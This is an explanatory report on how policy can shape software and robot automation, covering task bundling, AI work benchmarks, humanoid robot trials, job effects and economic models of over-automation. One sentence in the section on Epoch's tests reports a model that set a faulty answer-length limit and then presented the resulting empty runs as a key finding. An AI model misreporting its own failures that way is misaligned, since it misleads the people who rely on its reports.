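# How public policy can shape the automation of software work and physical labour over the next decade

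## What are virtual and physical automation, and where can policy act on them?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Governments already influence this through taxes on wages and equipment, safety rules, research funding and schooling, often without having automation in mind. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made automation a policy subject of its own. AI's effects on jobs were barely on the US policy agenda until 2026, according to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Many proposals have appeared since, but there is no agreed way to sort them.

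Virtual automation is AI or other software doing work that a person could do entirely on a computer. Physical automation is robots, driverless vehicles and other machines doing work that requires acting on the material world. They differ in cost, speed and the laws that apply to them, so a policy that suits one may not work for the other.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as something that senses information, makes decisions based on it and takes physical action in response. This test is usable, but the boundary is less clear in practice. The Japanese health ministry's list of care robots includes monitoring systems and communication aids, which take little physical action.

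*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets the amount of any task that gets done equal to L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. For cognitive tasks, α settles at a modest number. For physical tasks it is far larger, and for some it is infinite, meaning that no amount of computing power can do the task. The model assumes these values, but the assumption is common and explains why many forecasts show office work changing before construction.

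### A claims processor, an order picker and a nurse

An insurance claims processor's work is almost entirely virtual. *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, an entry in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists tasks such as reviewing claim forms, calculating the amount due, checking what the policy covers and contacting people for missing details. Apart from occasionally fetching a paper file, none of the listed tasks is physical. Every worker who answered O*NET's survey used email daily, and 91% sat continually or almost continually.

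A warehouse order picker's work is mainly physical. O*NET groups pickers with shop stockers, who together held 2.76 million American jobs in 2024, and ranks handling and moving objects first among their activities. This includes taking goods from bins, packing them, filling shelves and driving forklifts. Pickers also read orders, count stock and enter records, and warehouse software already directs much of what they do.

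Nursing combines physical and computer-based work. Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, timed nurses on three wards of a Singapore hospital over 48 shifts. On day shifts, registered nurses spent 30% of their task time on direct care, such as handling medicines and talking to patients, and 70% on indirect care away from the patient. The 70% overstates what software could take over, since it includes breaks, handovers and conversations with colleagues. The plainly computer-based work, typing into the medical record (14%) and reading it (12%), took about a quarter of task time. Nurses also did two or more things at once for 209 minutes of a day shift, so removing the typing may free less time than its 14% share. The proportions vary with the hospital and the method. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, a study of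 Italian wards, put direct care at about 45% of recorded time and indirect care at 24%, and counted walking, interruptions and personal time separately.

Many jobs mix virtual and physical tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had the language model GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database by whether someone could do it from home with a computer and an internet connection. It labelled about 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Epoch suggests that the results differ because Dingel and Neiman wanted to find out what people could manage from home in a pandemic.

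The two kinds of automation also limit each other. How much an economy gains from automating computer work depends on how easily that work can replace in-person work, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Epoch's calculation assumes that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the people displaced move into in-person work. With an elasticity of 0.5, roughly that between food and other goods, US output about doubles and then stalls because in-person work becomes the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold. Epoch leans towards the high figure, partly because US output fell only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working from home. This is weak evidence, because most of those workers were still doing their old jobs, which shows little about whether extra computer work could replace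 in-person work such as warehousing.

### What happens to a job when a machine takes part of it

The effect of automating one task in a job depends on which tasks remain. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did routine, rule-bound work 40 years ago, and computers have since taken over much of it. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them reconciling difficult accounts, which fewer people can do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing and left them counting and stacking, which many more people can do.

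Autor and Thompson find that across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by 18% where the expertise a job demanded rose by one standard deviation, and fell in proportion where it dropped. They separate this effect from the loss of tasks, which lowers both pay and employment. They measure expertise by how specialised the vocabulary of a task description is, and their data end before generative AI, so the figures are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for forecasting.

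Warehouse work is an example of how automation can lower the skill a job requires and later raise it. Inventory software first took the thinking out of the job, and Amazon hired enormous numbers of people to do the remaining physical work. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, which would leave fewer jobs, probably more technical and better paid.

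Firms can also change which tasks they bundle into a job. Splitting work finely lets a firm hire people with narrow skills, but every hand-off between them takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats this trade-off as a choice among the 2^(n−1) ways to divide a sequence of n steps into jobs, which makes four for a three-step process. If AI runs several steps in a row, the worker needs only the skill to check the end result, and broad jobs become cheaper to fill. Whether jobs broaden depends on how much the AI reduces the skill and time required, compared with the coordination that remains.

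Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, examine when a human stays in the job. In a weak bundle, a firm can separate a task from the rest of the job cheaply. AI then does that task alone, the job narrows, and demand for workers can fall if customers buy little more as the price drops. In a strong bundle, the firm cannot separate the tasks cheaply, so AI improves the work without replacing the person. Claims processing looks like a weak bundle, since one clerk can check a form and another can approve the payment. Nursing looks like a stronger one, because the nurse who hands over a pill also notices that the patient is confused.

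The number of jobs can also grow. AI raises productivity by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a firm can use that gain to produce more or to employ fewer people. It will tend to hire if demand for its product grows at least as fast as output per worker. Most of this reasoning is still theoretical, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that there is limited direct evidence of how AI changes the way tasks are bundled in real projects.

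### From capability to adjustment

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ sharply because they depend on how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads, how far it can substitute for people, and how well firms and workers adapt (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These factors form a sequence, and a government can act at each step.

| Link | What happens | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system or robot performs a task under test | Fund research, or restrict it |
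| Product | A supplier makes something reliable, affordable and legal to use | License products, set safety standards, assign liability |
| Adoption | Firms and public bodies use it in real work | Tax or subsidise its purchase and use, or buy it for public services |
| Displacement | Workers lose jobs or hours because a machine does their tasks | Regulate dismissal, reserve some decisions for people |
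| Adjustment | Displaced workers retrain, find other work or stop working | Pay benefits, fund training, help with job search |

No link in this chain follows automatically from the one before. Tyson and Zysman argue in *Automation, AI & Work* (2022) that science determines whether a machine could do a task, but firms decide whether to use one, under the taxes, institutions and market conditions they face. Many capable systems cost too much to adopt. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines computer vision, where each further step towards human accuracy costs more than the last. For most tasks worth automating, the cheapest arrangement is for software to handle the easy cases and a person to handle the hard ones. When a supplier spreads the cost of developing one system across many customers, more tasks become worth automating, and to a greater degree.

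Adoption needs a strict definition too, because nearly every office worker now uses AI in some way. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as economically exposed only if the technology is good, reliable and cheap enough that typical employers would cut human labour on a significant part of it. A nurse's use of a chatbot to reword a leaflet would not meet this definition.

Japan has subsidised both the development and the purchase of robots for nursing homes. From 2013, ministries chose care tasks, such as moving residents, and subsidised the development of robots for them. From 2015, some prefectures also subsidised purchases, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000, per robot. Eggleston and colleagues used differences in the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise to separate the robots' effect from other differences between homes that bought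 them and homes that did not. Using data from 2017, they found that homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that staff effort shifted towards "human touch" tasks.

So adoption there did not displace workers, but the setting helped. Care homes had about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the Japanese average, and the government fixed their prices and minimum staffing. An employer with plenty of applicants and no minimum staffing rule might use the same machine quite differently.

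The last link, adjustment capacity, is often the slowest. It is the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain or place in new jobs each year. New jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost their old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers, and that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising in the Industrial Revolution.

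### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings sorts the available policies into four groups. Brakes slow automation to gain time. Illinois, for example, passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers. Bills in New York, for example, would tax companies for replacing staff or withhold subsidies from them. Buffers cushion losses, for instance through wage insurance, a temporary payment to people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Shifts change how a society organises work and income, for instance through a shorter working week or a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

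Brookings argues that policy can slow labour automation without discouraging the use of AI. For example, the law could let a hospital use software to draft nurses' notes but forbid it to replace nurses with the software. This approach works well where the benefit of AI is better or faster work, but less well where a firm mainly wants to cut its wage bill, because a rule that protects the jobs also removes much of the reason to adopt AI.

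The groups also overlap. Brookings classes New York's proposed taxes as steers, but it describes the "robot tax" that Bill Gates suggested nearly a decade ago as a way to slow automation, which would make that tax a brake.

### Pace, direction and distribution

One tool can belong to several groups, so it helps to consider each policy's purpose separately. Some policies aim to influence the pace of automation, meaning how quickly tasks pass from people to machines. Whether that pace is too fast depends on how well the affected economy can adjust. A rate of job loss that a growing region absorbs in a year could leave a one-industry town with lasting unemployment.

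Others aim to influence its direction, meaning which tasks machines take over and whether they replace workers or make them more productive without removing the need for them. Economists call the latter augmentation. Usage data from Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, suggest that the direction depends heavily on how firms deploy a model, and not only on the technology. When firms built Claude into their own software, 77% of the recorded exchanges showed automation, with the task handed over to Claude, and 12% showed augmentation. In the company's chat application the split was nearly even. These figures are a year old and cover one company's customers, who choose between the two products according to the task.

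Well-meant rules about the direction of automation can also have unintended effects. A human-in-the-loop rule, which legally requires a person to make or review a decision in which software is used, protects only part of a bundle of tasks. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that such protection can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, an insurer under a review rule might keep its senior adjuster but cut the clerks who prepared the files.

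Distribution concerns who receives the gains from automation. A common measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. A government can pursue this aim without trying to change the pace or direction of automation, for example by letting firms automate freely and paying every citizen a dividend from a public fund. It can also use a robot tax to pursue all three aims. The tax would slow the spread of robots, an exemption for machines that assist workers would change the kind firms buy, and the revenue could pay for retraining.

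### Leave it to firms, or guide it?

People who would leave adoption to firms argue that governments know too little to direct it. Managers can see which tasks a machine does well, and a wrong guess costs them their own money. Autor and Thompson do not share this view, but their findings on clerks lend it some support. If exposure to a technology can raise wages as easily as lower them, officials may retrain people who were about to earn more. International rivalry is another reason to hold back, since a country that slows its firms may lose ground. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, frames the problem as a trade-off between growth and inequality under competition between the United States and China.

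The opposing camp holds that firms already respond to incentives that governments created. Tyson and Zysman's point about taxes and institutions supports this view. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that governments should use public purchasing, taxes and investment to favour technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable. A distorted tax code only partly justifies this, because a government could equalise the tax treatment of workers and machines and intervene no further.

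*A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, observes that firms can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same people. It urges them to plan for more output before they cut staff. Anthropic sells AI tools to firms whichever option they choose. Whether advice is enough depends on how often a firm's most profitable choice is also the better one for its workers and everyone else.

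## How far has each kind of automation come, and why do they move at different speeds?

Firms face that choice only where a machine can already do the work. By late 2026 AI can do a large share of individual computer tasks to a usable standard, though it still needs supervision on longer tasks. General-purpose robots are further behind, and firms have only begun to try them on production lines. National employment figures show little effect from either, apart from weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

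### What AI can do at a computer

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, is the broadest test of AI on office tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in the O*NET occupational database where a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into about 12,000 concrete examples. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people who had done that kind of work rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive them. A 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

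Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, half scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose quickly, from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 50%, and installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, at 69%. This does not show that repair jobs are at risk, because the study tested only the written work that goes with repairs.

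The study's title refers to two ways in which AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at everything. Mertens and colleagues tell the two apart by how much success falls as tasks get longer. They fit the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

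where p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7 and T is the number of minutes a person needs for the task. A one-hour task gives a 63% chance of success and a ten-hour task 57%, so length matters surprisingly little. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier tested software and research tasks and found a slope four times as steep. With that slope, a success rate of 60% would drop to about 34% on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may explain much of the difference, since METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer and theirs are more open-ended.

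If models improve gradually across text-based tasks, governments would have several years' warning of large changes. But workers could not avoid those changes by moving to other text-based tasks, because models would be improving at those too.

The test measured written answers, but most jobs involve more than that. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the instructions capped the reply at 700 words. No model had to find a missing file, ask a colleague what the customer meant or work through a company's own software, so the figures overstate how much work a firm could simply hand over. They also understate what current models can do, because the newest models in the sample date from 2025.

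Whole projects are much harder for AI than single answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave AI agents complete freelance projects that people had already done for pay. In 2025 the best agent finished 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard, while the best models passed more than 70% of Mertens and colleagues' shorter, self-contained tasks. Nearly half of the failed project submissions were below the quality a client would accept, and over a third were incomplete or malformed, with missing source files or videos that stopped early. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

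Epoch AI has run a more recent test based on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against the standard it applies to employees, where 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

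This does not mean Epoch is two-thirds of the way to automation, because it would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee, and the models may have earned their marks on the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. However, Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it.

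In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard either. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top ranking did not mean that a model was ready to take over the work. Both rounds cover a handful of tasks at one research organisation, whose work is probably more open-ended than an insurance clerk's.

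Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, comes to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. Mollick judges AI to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some areas. This judgement does not cover most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### What robots can do, and where they work

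In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots, made by Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in containers with a 96% success rate. One AI model handled the overall workflow, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

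The trial is a proof of concept. DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on those details. If a robot handled one bracket a minute and failed on 4% of them, someone would have to step in about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

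DeepMind's other results for the same model vary widely by task, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and success at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan went from 0% to 52%, which is fast progress but still too unreliable for a commercial cleaning robot.

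Success also depends on the type of hand. In tests of the version that DeepMind released in July 2026, robots with simple grippers succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Robots with five-finger hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 44% at tying a rubbish bag.

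Most robots already in everyday use are built for a narrow range of tasks. Amazon had more than 750,000 in its warehouses, from wheeled platforms that carry shelves to arms that sort products, when Sexton (2025) wrote *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* for the think tank Third Way. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was then running driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Humanoids were at a far earlier stage, with one maker, 1X Technologies, planning trials in a few hundred homes. These figures, from early 2025 or before, give a sense of how far general-purpose robots trailed those built for one job.

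### Effects on jobs so far

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of the company's research to conclude that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, with roughly one open job for each unemployed person. McCrory also found that unemployment had not worsened more among workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs.

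The finding is in tension with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, although Amodei's public statements have done little to serve that interest. A more serious limitation is that McCrory measures exposure by what people do with Claude, so the comparison could miss jobs that other companies' models affect.

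McCrory did find that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year, which fits earlier research at Stanford. Hiring can weaken while unemployment stays steady. An insurer that stops recruiting trainee claims processors dismisses nobody, and the people it would have hired may take other jobs or stay in education. US statistics also classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. Comparing unemployment across occupations will therefore tend to miss the group that AI seems most likely to have affected.

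Economists struggle to tell how much of the weaker hiring comes from AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are concentrated in software, finance and media, where employers also respond strongly to interest rates and may have hired too many people after the pandemic. A fall in junior hiring there could come from AI, from borrowing costs, or from managers holding back because they expect AI to do the work soon. Meanwhile, spending on data centres creates work for builders and electricians, which adds to total employment even if office jobs shrink. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would give the most useful evidence, but firms choose when to adopt, and those that move early may have been growing faster anyway.

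### Why software spreads faster than robots

Virtual automation expands faster than physical automation partly because software is cheaper to copy than robots. An insurer that wants software to read 10,000 claims instead of 100 can buy the extra computing time almost at once, while a warehouse that wants a hundred times as many robots has to buy a hundred times as many machines. Computing also depends on chips, data centres and power supplies that someone must build, but the same chip can process claims in the morning and write code in the afternoon for customers anywhere, whereas a robot works on one site. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year, and that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

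The two kinds of automation also differ in their training data. Developers trained language models on enormous quantities of text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable store of recordings exists for physical skills, such as how a hand adjusts its grip on a slipping box, so robot developers have to produce much of this data themselves by guiding machines through movements or simulating them. Sexton describes how they build a virtual copy of a robot and let it practise in a physics simulation, which is much faster than practising in a workshop.

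Simulation helps least with rare events. A driverless car handles ordinary traffic easily, but it must also handle erratic drivers and extreme weather, which are common enough over a car's lifetime to matter. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that each unusual case is rare but such cases are frequent in total. A claims system meets unusual cases too, but it can set a strange form aside for a person to review, while a car on a motorway has to respond immediately.

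Physical automation also requires building machines, and a manufacturer can expand only as fast as it can add factories, suppliers and trained staff. According to Gasgoo, the hand on the robot in the Mercedes trial can move in 22 separate ways, and each movement needs parts that a supplier must make precisely and in volume. Prices should fall as production grows, but each machine will still contain metal, motors and batteries.

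Robots also wear out, and a technician has to go to each broken one with a spare part, whereas a developer can give every user a corrected model on the same day. Until the robot is repaired, the firm needs a spare machine or a person who can take over, and paying for either reduces the saving that justified the robot. These costs are hardest on small firms, which cannot spread a technician's wages over hundreds of machines.

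Safety approval takes time for a related reason. An injury can't be undone the way an insurer can usually correct a wrong letter, so regulators, insurers and factory managers want evidence before a heavy machine works near people. Evidence about rare accidents is slow to collect. A common statistical rule is that 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in N hours requires about 3N hours without one. Showing that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would therefore take about three million hours without a serious injury, or 1,000 robots working nonstop for more than four months. Rules on driverless vehicles add further delays.

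Physical automation also moves more slowly because firms already own equipment that works. Most offices can start using a new AI model on the computers they have. A factory with a ten-year-old conveyor line has a reason to wait until it wears out, because a robot would have to cost less than keeping the line running. Suppose equipment lasts 15 years and firms replace it only when it wears out. Even if every buyer chose the new technology from tomorrow, only a third of the stock would have changed after five years.

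### Could robots catch up?

Progress in AI models is the main reason to doubt that the gap will last. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that its model could control an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions had controlled only the upper body. The Robot Report, citing DeepMind, says another version can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. The company also uses a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training scenes and analyse why robots fail.

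Humanoids might also let factories automate without building new lines. Workplaces suit the human body, so a robot of that shape could in principle stand at the same bench and use the same tools. Safety may be easier to achieve than it was for cars, as Sexton argues, because humanoids are much lighter and slower. But a robot lifting a hospital patient could still do serious harm, even at walking pace.

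Office automation is slower than the capability figures suggest. Mertens and colleagues gave each model all the information it needed, but in a real firm that information may be spread across several old systems, held in someone's head, or restricted by privacy rules. Connecting a model to it costs money that small firms may struggle to recover. If these costs fall slowly, many offices could still be working as they do now while large warehouses, which already rely on machines, add more.

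These arguments apply mostly to training data and the equipment firms already own. Better models do much less to help firms produce motors, repair joints or collect three million accident-free hours. Physical automation could therefore catch up with software automation in capability quite quickly but remain far behind in adoption. In that case, a government that judged progress only by demonstrations would expect physical jobs to disappear sooner than they do.

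### If AI automated only remote work

Epoch AI's estimate of what automating remote work would do to US output, which assumes no progress in robots, uses a standard formula from economics:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of in-person work, and A is general productivity. α is the initial weight of remote work, which Epoch sets at 0.34, its figure for the share of tasks that people can do remotely. ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

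In the most cautious case, A, R and N start at 1 and AI multiplies remote work by 100. If 34 of every 100 workers were remote and half of them move to in-person jobs, as Epoch assumes, 17 join the other 66 and N rises to about 1.26. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9 times its starting level. If none of the displaced workers had found in-person jobs, output would have reached only 1.5 times that level. Much of the gain in this case therefore depends on adjustment capacity and not on AI.

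Other elasticities, with the same hundredfold increase in remote work, give very different results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output as a multiple of the starting level | Share of income going to in-person work (66% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 99% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 31% |
| 4 | 26 | 7% |
| 10 | 31 | 4% |

The income shares assume that each kind of work earns what it adds to output. They depend mostly on whether the elasticity is below or above 1. If it is below 1, remote work shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did in the US, where it became so productive that it fell to between 1% and 2% of the economy. If it is above 1, remote work grows in importance, as the British textile industry did during the Industrial Revolution when machines made textiles cheaper.

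Epoch leans towards a high value for two reasons. It fitted the formula to US data since 2008, including the pandemic, and got 12.9, though it urges great caution about that figure. It also looked at research on how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most estimates lie between 1 and 3, and a review that corrected for journals' tendency to publish low values suggested about 4.

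Both grounds are weak. Skilled work is not the same as remote work. A nurse is skilled but works in person, while a call-centre agent may have no degree and work from home. The estimates also come from fairly small changes in the mix of workers, and Epoch applies them to a hundredfold or thousandfold change, where the elasticity could be quite different. For example, a firm may be able to replace one in five site visits with a video call but have no substitute for the rest.

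The pandemic evidence has its own problems, some of which Epoch acknowledges. Output may have held up because much more than 34% of work could always have been done from home. If so, and if AI could do the extra work too, automation would have a larger effect than Epoch estimates. Official figures may also have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

The 34% is uncertain too, because Epoch checked only a small random sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand. A share of tasks can also differ from the share of the economy those tasks represent. In the earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, the 37% of jobs that people could do from home accounted for 46% of US wages.

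The formula also contains no dates. Epoch gets its growth rates, more than 7% a year in the cautious case and more than 25% in the optimistic one, by assuming that the whole change takes a decade. It could take much longer, because models don't yet meet Epoch's own standard for staff work.

The model still helps show which policies would matter. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages for in-person work more than double, so a government would do well to help office workers move into nursing or construction. With an elasticity of 10, those wages rise by only about 40% while output grows thirtyfold, so retraining would leave people with a very small share of the gains.

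## Why might firms automate too much, or the wrong work?

Firms decide how much work to automate by comparing the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine. The case for leaving this decision to them is that the money they save leads to more spending, which creates jobs elsewhere, often of a new kind. A firm can invest the savings, raise the pay of its remaining staff or cut its prices, as the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organisation, explains in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*.

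Considerable historical evidence supports this account. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, and labour's share of US income rose over the first eight decades of the 20th century even as factories mechanised. EIG's example is the telephone switchboard. In the 1930s AT&T began replacing operators, then one of the most common jobs for American women, with mechanical switches. Later generations of young women found other work without a significant fall in wages, but the operators themselves often lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who were tended to earn less.

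In economic theory, firms in competitive markets choose the technology that produces the most from the available labour and equipment, and a government can then tax the winners to compensate the losers. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows that this result fails if the government cannot make those transfers, or if firms or workers have market power. It can also fail if one firm's layoffs reduce another firm's sales.

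### How firms can cut more jobs than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of N identical firms whose customers include their own workers. Each firm has L tasks, each done by one worker for a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. The firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. It starts with the easiest, and connecting AI to each further task costs more. Averaged over all L tasks, this integration cost is (k/2)α², where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

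Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods. People who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old pay from new work or benefits. Each layoff therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the sector's sales equally. A firm that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Its profit per task, compared with a world without automation, changes by

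sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks that the N firms automate. When one firm raises α, the average rises by only 1/N as much. The firm stops automating when the saving on the next task equals its own share of the lost sales plus the integration cost, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and choose α = (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

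Suppose there are ten firms, with s = 0.5, ℓ = 0.2 and k = 1. These values could arise if the wage is 1, AI does a task for 0.5, workers spend 40% of their income in the sector, and people who lose their jobs recover half their pay. Each firm automates 0.5 − 0.2/10, or 48% of its tasks. If the firms cooperated, they would automate 0.5 − 0.2, or 30%. A tax of 0.18 on each automated task would close the gap by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose.

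Firms and workers both lose from the extra automation. When automation rises from 30% to 48%, each firm's gain falls from 0.045 to 0.029 per task, and the drop in workers' total income grows from 15% to 24%.

Knowing this would not stop the firms, because each makes the most profit by automating 48% of its tasks, whatever the others do. If five of the ten agreed to hold back, they would aim for 40%, but each could make more profit by breaking the agreement. The problem is worse when every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0) and a layoff reduces total sales by more than it saves in costs. With s = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6, a firm that automates alone gains 0.44 per task, but if all ten automate, each loses 0.1 per task.

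Several familiar policies barely change the incentive to automate. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profits whatever the firm does, so the most profitable plan stays the same. A universal basic income adds a constant amount to spending, which does not change what one more layoff costs the firm. Making firms share half their profits with workers would lower the rate in the example only from 48% to 47.6%.

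### What the result depends on

The gap varies with the number of firms and with how well displaced workers recover.

| Change to the example | Rate firms choose | Cooperative rate | Tax per task that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 30% | 0.18 |
| Two firms | 40% | 30% | 0.10 |
| One firm | 30% | 30% | None |
| Displaced workers recover 75% of their pay | 49% | 40% | 0.09 |
| Displaced workers recover all their pay | 50% | 50% | None |
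| Displaced workers earn 50% more than before | 52% | 70% | A subsidy of 0.18 |

A single firm has no rivals to pass the loss to, so there is no gap between the automation rate it chooses and the cooperative rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in sectors with many small competitors, not among the dominant technology companies. Quick rehiring also closes the gap, because it raises the cooperative rate while barely changing firms' own choices. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers suffered large, lasting earnings losses in past mass displacements.

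The share of income that workers spend in the sector matters just as much. Insurance clerks, for example, spend little of their pay on insurance. If the sector received 2% of workers' spending instead of 40%, the gap would shrink to less than one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly reply that layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in all the others, but this means their argument is strong only if much of the economy automates at once.

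At that scale a government would probably respond. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI can cause a slump by moving income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. They find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy. However, it faces a harder choice between inflation and unemployment in the short run, and may later be unable to cut interest rates below zero. If the central bank could replace all the spending that layoffs remove, ℓ would effectively be zero and there would be no reason for the tax.

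Owners also spend money, though the basic model assumes they spend nothing in the sector. If they spent 40% of their profits there, firms in the example would still automate about 47%. Investment also creates demand. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is hard to square with a collapse in demand. Albrecht was answering a different, more dramatic prediction, in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other without limit, and argues that falling prices would slow the decline.

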